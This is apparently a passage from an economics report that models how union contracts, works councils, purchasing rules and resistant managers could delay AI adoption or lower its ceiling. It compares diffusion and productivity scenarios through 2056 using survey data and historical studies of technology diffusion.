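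| Input | What is known | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Work that American union contracts could hold up | Unions have under 10% of office workers, and 1–2% in finance and professional services | Good as an upper limit |
| Work that European works councils could hold up | About four in ten German private-sector employees have one, and French firms with 50 or more staff must consult one | Good for coverage |
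| Work waiting for a purchase | Large organizations generally have purchasing rules, but nobody has measured how much AI use waits for them | Guess |
| Work under managers who would block AI | Surveys record intentions and opinions | Guess |
| Length of the delay | One or two months for a French consultation, one to two years for a federal cloud approval, up to two and a half years at one plant with a new production system | Measured in single cases |
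| Chance of getting around it | Many employees use unapproved tools, mostly for shallow tasks | Guess |

The union row is the easiest to use. If contracts kept AI at today's level until 2030 for 5% of the affected work in the United States, the diffusion share would be 38.5% and the TFP gain would be 3.1%, which is 0.1 percentage points lower. The 5% assumption is generous because most union contracts do not ban AI.

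A forecaster has to estimate managers' resistance from a proxy, such as the 13% of managers who expected AI to displace labour in the survey experiment by Merritt and colleagues. If these managers controlled 13% of the affected work and all delayed AI there by two years, the gain would be 3.0%. But many of them may support AI anyway, and managers who now expect it to help their staff may change their minds. To reach the 30% in the first illustration, more than twice as many managers would have to block AI successfully.

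Comparisons between countries give a rough idea of how much employers' attitudes matter. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Does AI Adoption Differ So Much across Countries?* (2026) associates up to about five points of the 11-point gap in AI use at work between American and European workers with employers' encouragement. Weekly use at work in the United States rose from 28.2% to 39.2% in seven quarters, according to The FRED Blog. At that pace, a five-point rise would take about nine months.

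A new nine-month delay in every organization would lower the 2030 TFP gain from 3.2% to 2.5%. The true effect of encouragement could be smaller than nine months, because employers may encourage AI where workers already use it. But many American employers do not encourage AI either, so the comparison leaves out any delay that Europe and the United States share. Demirer notes that American retailers adopted scanners and barcodes four to six years ahead of European ones. That lag also reflects market differences unrelated to managers or unions, so it is a poor guide to how long internal resistance alone delays adoption.

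The chance of getting around resistance, b, is the weakest input. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* repeats a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools their employer has banned. Even if the report is right, setting b to one half would be a mistake, because unofficial use is mostly shallow. If unofficial use recovered a tenth of the lost use, the standstill for 30% of the tasks would still leave the diffusion share at 34%, to the nearest point.

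Surveys of workers cannot easily improve these guesses. Bick and colleagues find that measures of which tasks AI can affect explain only about half of the variation in AI use across workers. The rest includes the effects of resistance, but also of habits, skill and differences in how useful the tools are.

### A delay or a lower ceiling

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving fast but says that "diffusion of the technology will likely be more challenging than people think", according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). A forecaster who agrees still has to decide whether organizations will start using AI later or will always use less of it.

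Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957) fitted logistic curves to the spread of hybrid seed across the United States and compared when each curve started, how steeply it rose and where it levelled off. Start dates depended on how profitable an area was for seed producers to enter. The steepness and ceiling depended, at least in part, on how much farmers gained by switching. Similarly, a union contract that expires on a fixed date mainly affects when AI adoption starts. If the department head deciding on an AI tool would lose personally from it, switching is less attractive, which could slow the rise or lower the ceiling.

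The table extends the scenario's curve past 2030. It adds a case in which organizations with 30% of the affected tasks never go beyond today's 10%, which lowers the overall ceiling to 73%.

| Diffusion share | Start of 2030 | Mid-2031 | Mid-2036 | Mid-2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added resistance | 40% | 59% | 95% | 100% |
| Two-year standstill, 30% of tasks | 34% | 51% | 93% | 100% |
| Two-year standstill, all tasks | 19% | 34% | 87% | 100% |
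| Growth a quarter slower | 30% | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| 30% of tasks never pass 10% | 31% | 44% | 69% | 73% |

A delay lowers the diffusion share most where the curve is steepest. In this scenario, the gap between the original path and one that runs two years late is widest in late 2031, at 25 points, so a five-year forecast made in 2026 falls close to that peak. A standstill in every organization lowers the diffusion share in mid-2031 by 42%. By 2056 it no longer affects the share, but it reduces total use over the thirty years by about 7%.

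Delay also raises growth later. Between mid-2031 and mid-2036 the diffusion share rises by 36 points on the original path and by 53 points after the two-year standstill. A forecaster who expects resistance to hold AI back until 2030 should therefore expect faster growth from AI in the early 2030s, as long as the resistance ends.

A lower ceiling has the opposite pattern. In 2030, when the delayed organizations have caught up only a little, a two-year standstill and a permanent refusal for the same 30% of tasks give shares of 34% and 31%, too close for any survey to separate reliably. By 2056 the shares differ by 27 points. A forecast for that year therefore depends little on purchasing delays and much more on which work people will reserve for themselves indefinitely.

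Internal resistance mostly ended in the historical cases, including among New York's printers and on the West Coast docks. Contracts expire and managers retire. Laws and professional licensing can last longer, but they are obstacles outside the organization.

Evidence from whole countries suggests that adopters may not all eventually reach the same level of use. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimate that countries outside the West used technologies about half as intensively as Western countries on average, and that this gap has grown over time. Their model allows for interest groups that use politics to limit a technology, and for other obstacles such as poor access to credit, but they do not estimate how much each contributes. Differences in use can last a very long time, though a company's internal politics may have little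 to do with them.

The logistic curve is also an assumption. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve when measured by how intensively people use them. The diffusion share measures intensity, so the exact percentages for 2036 are not very reliable. The conclusion about horizons depends less on the curve, because a fixed delay matters less over time on any path that eventually levels off, while a lower ceiling continues to matter.
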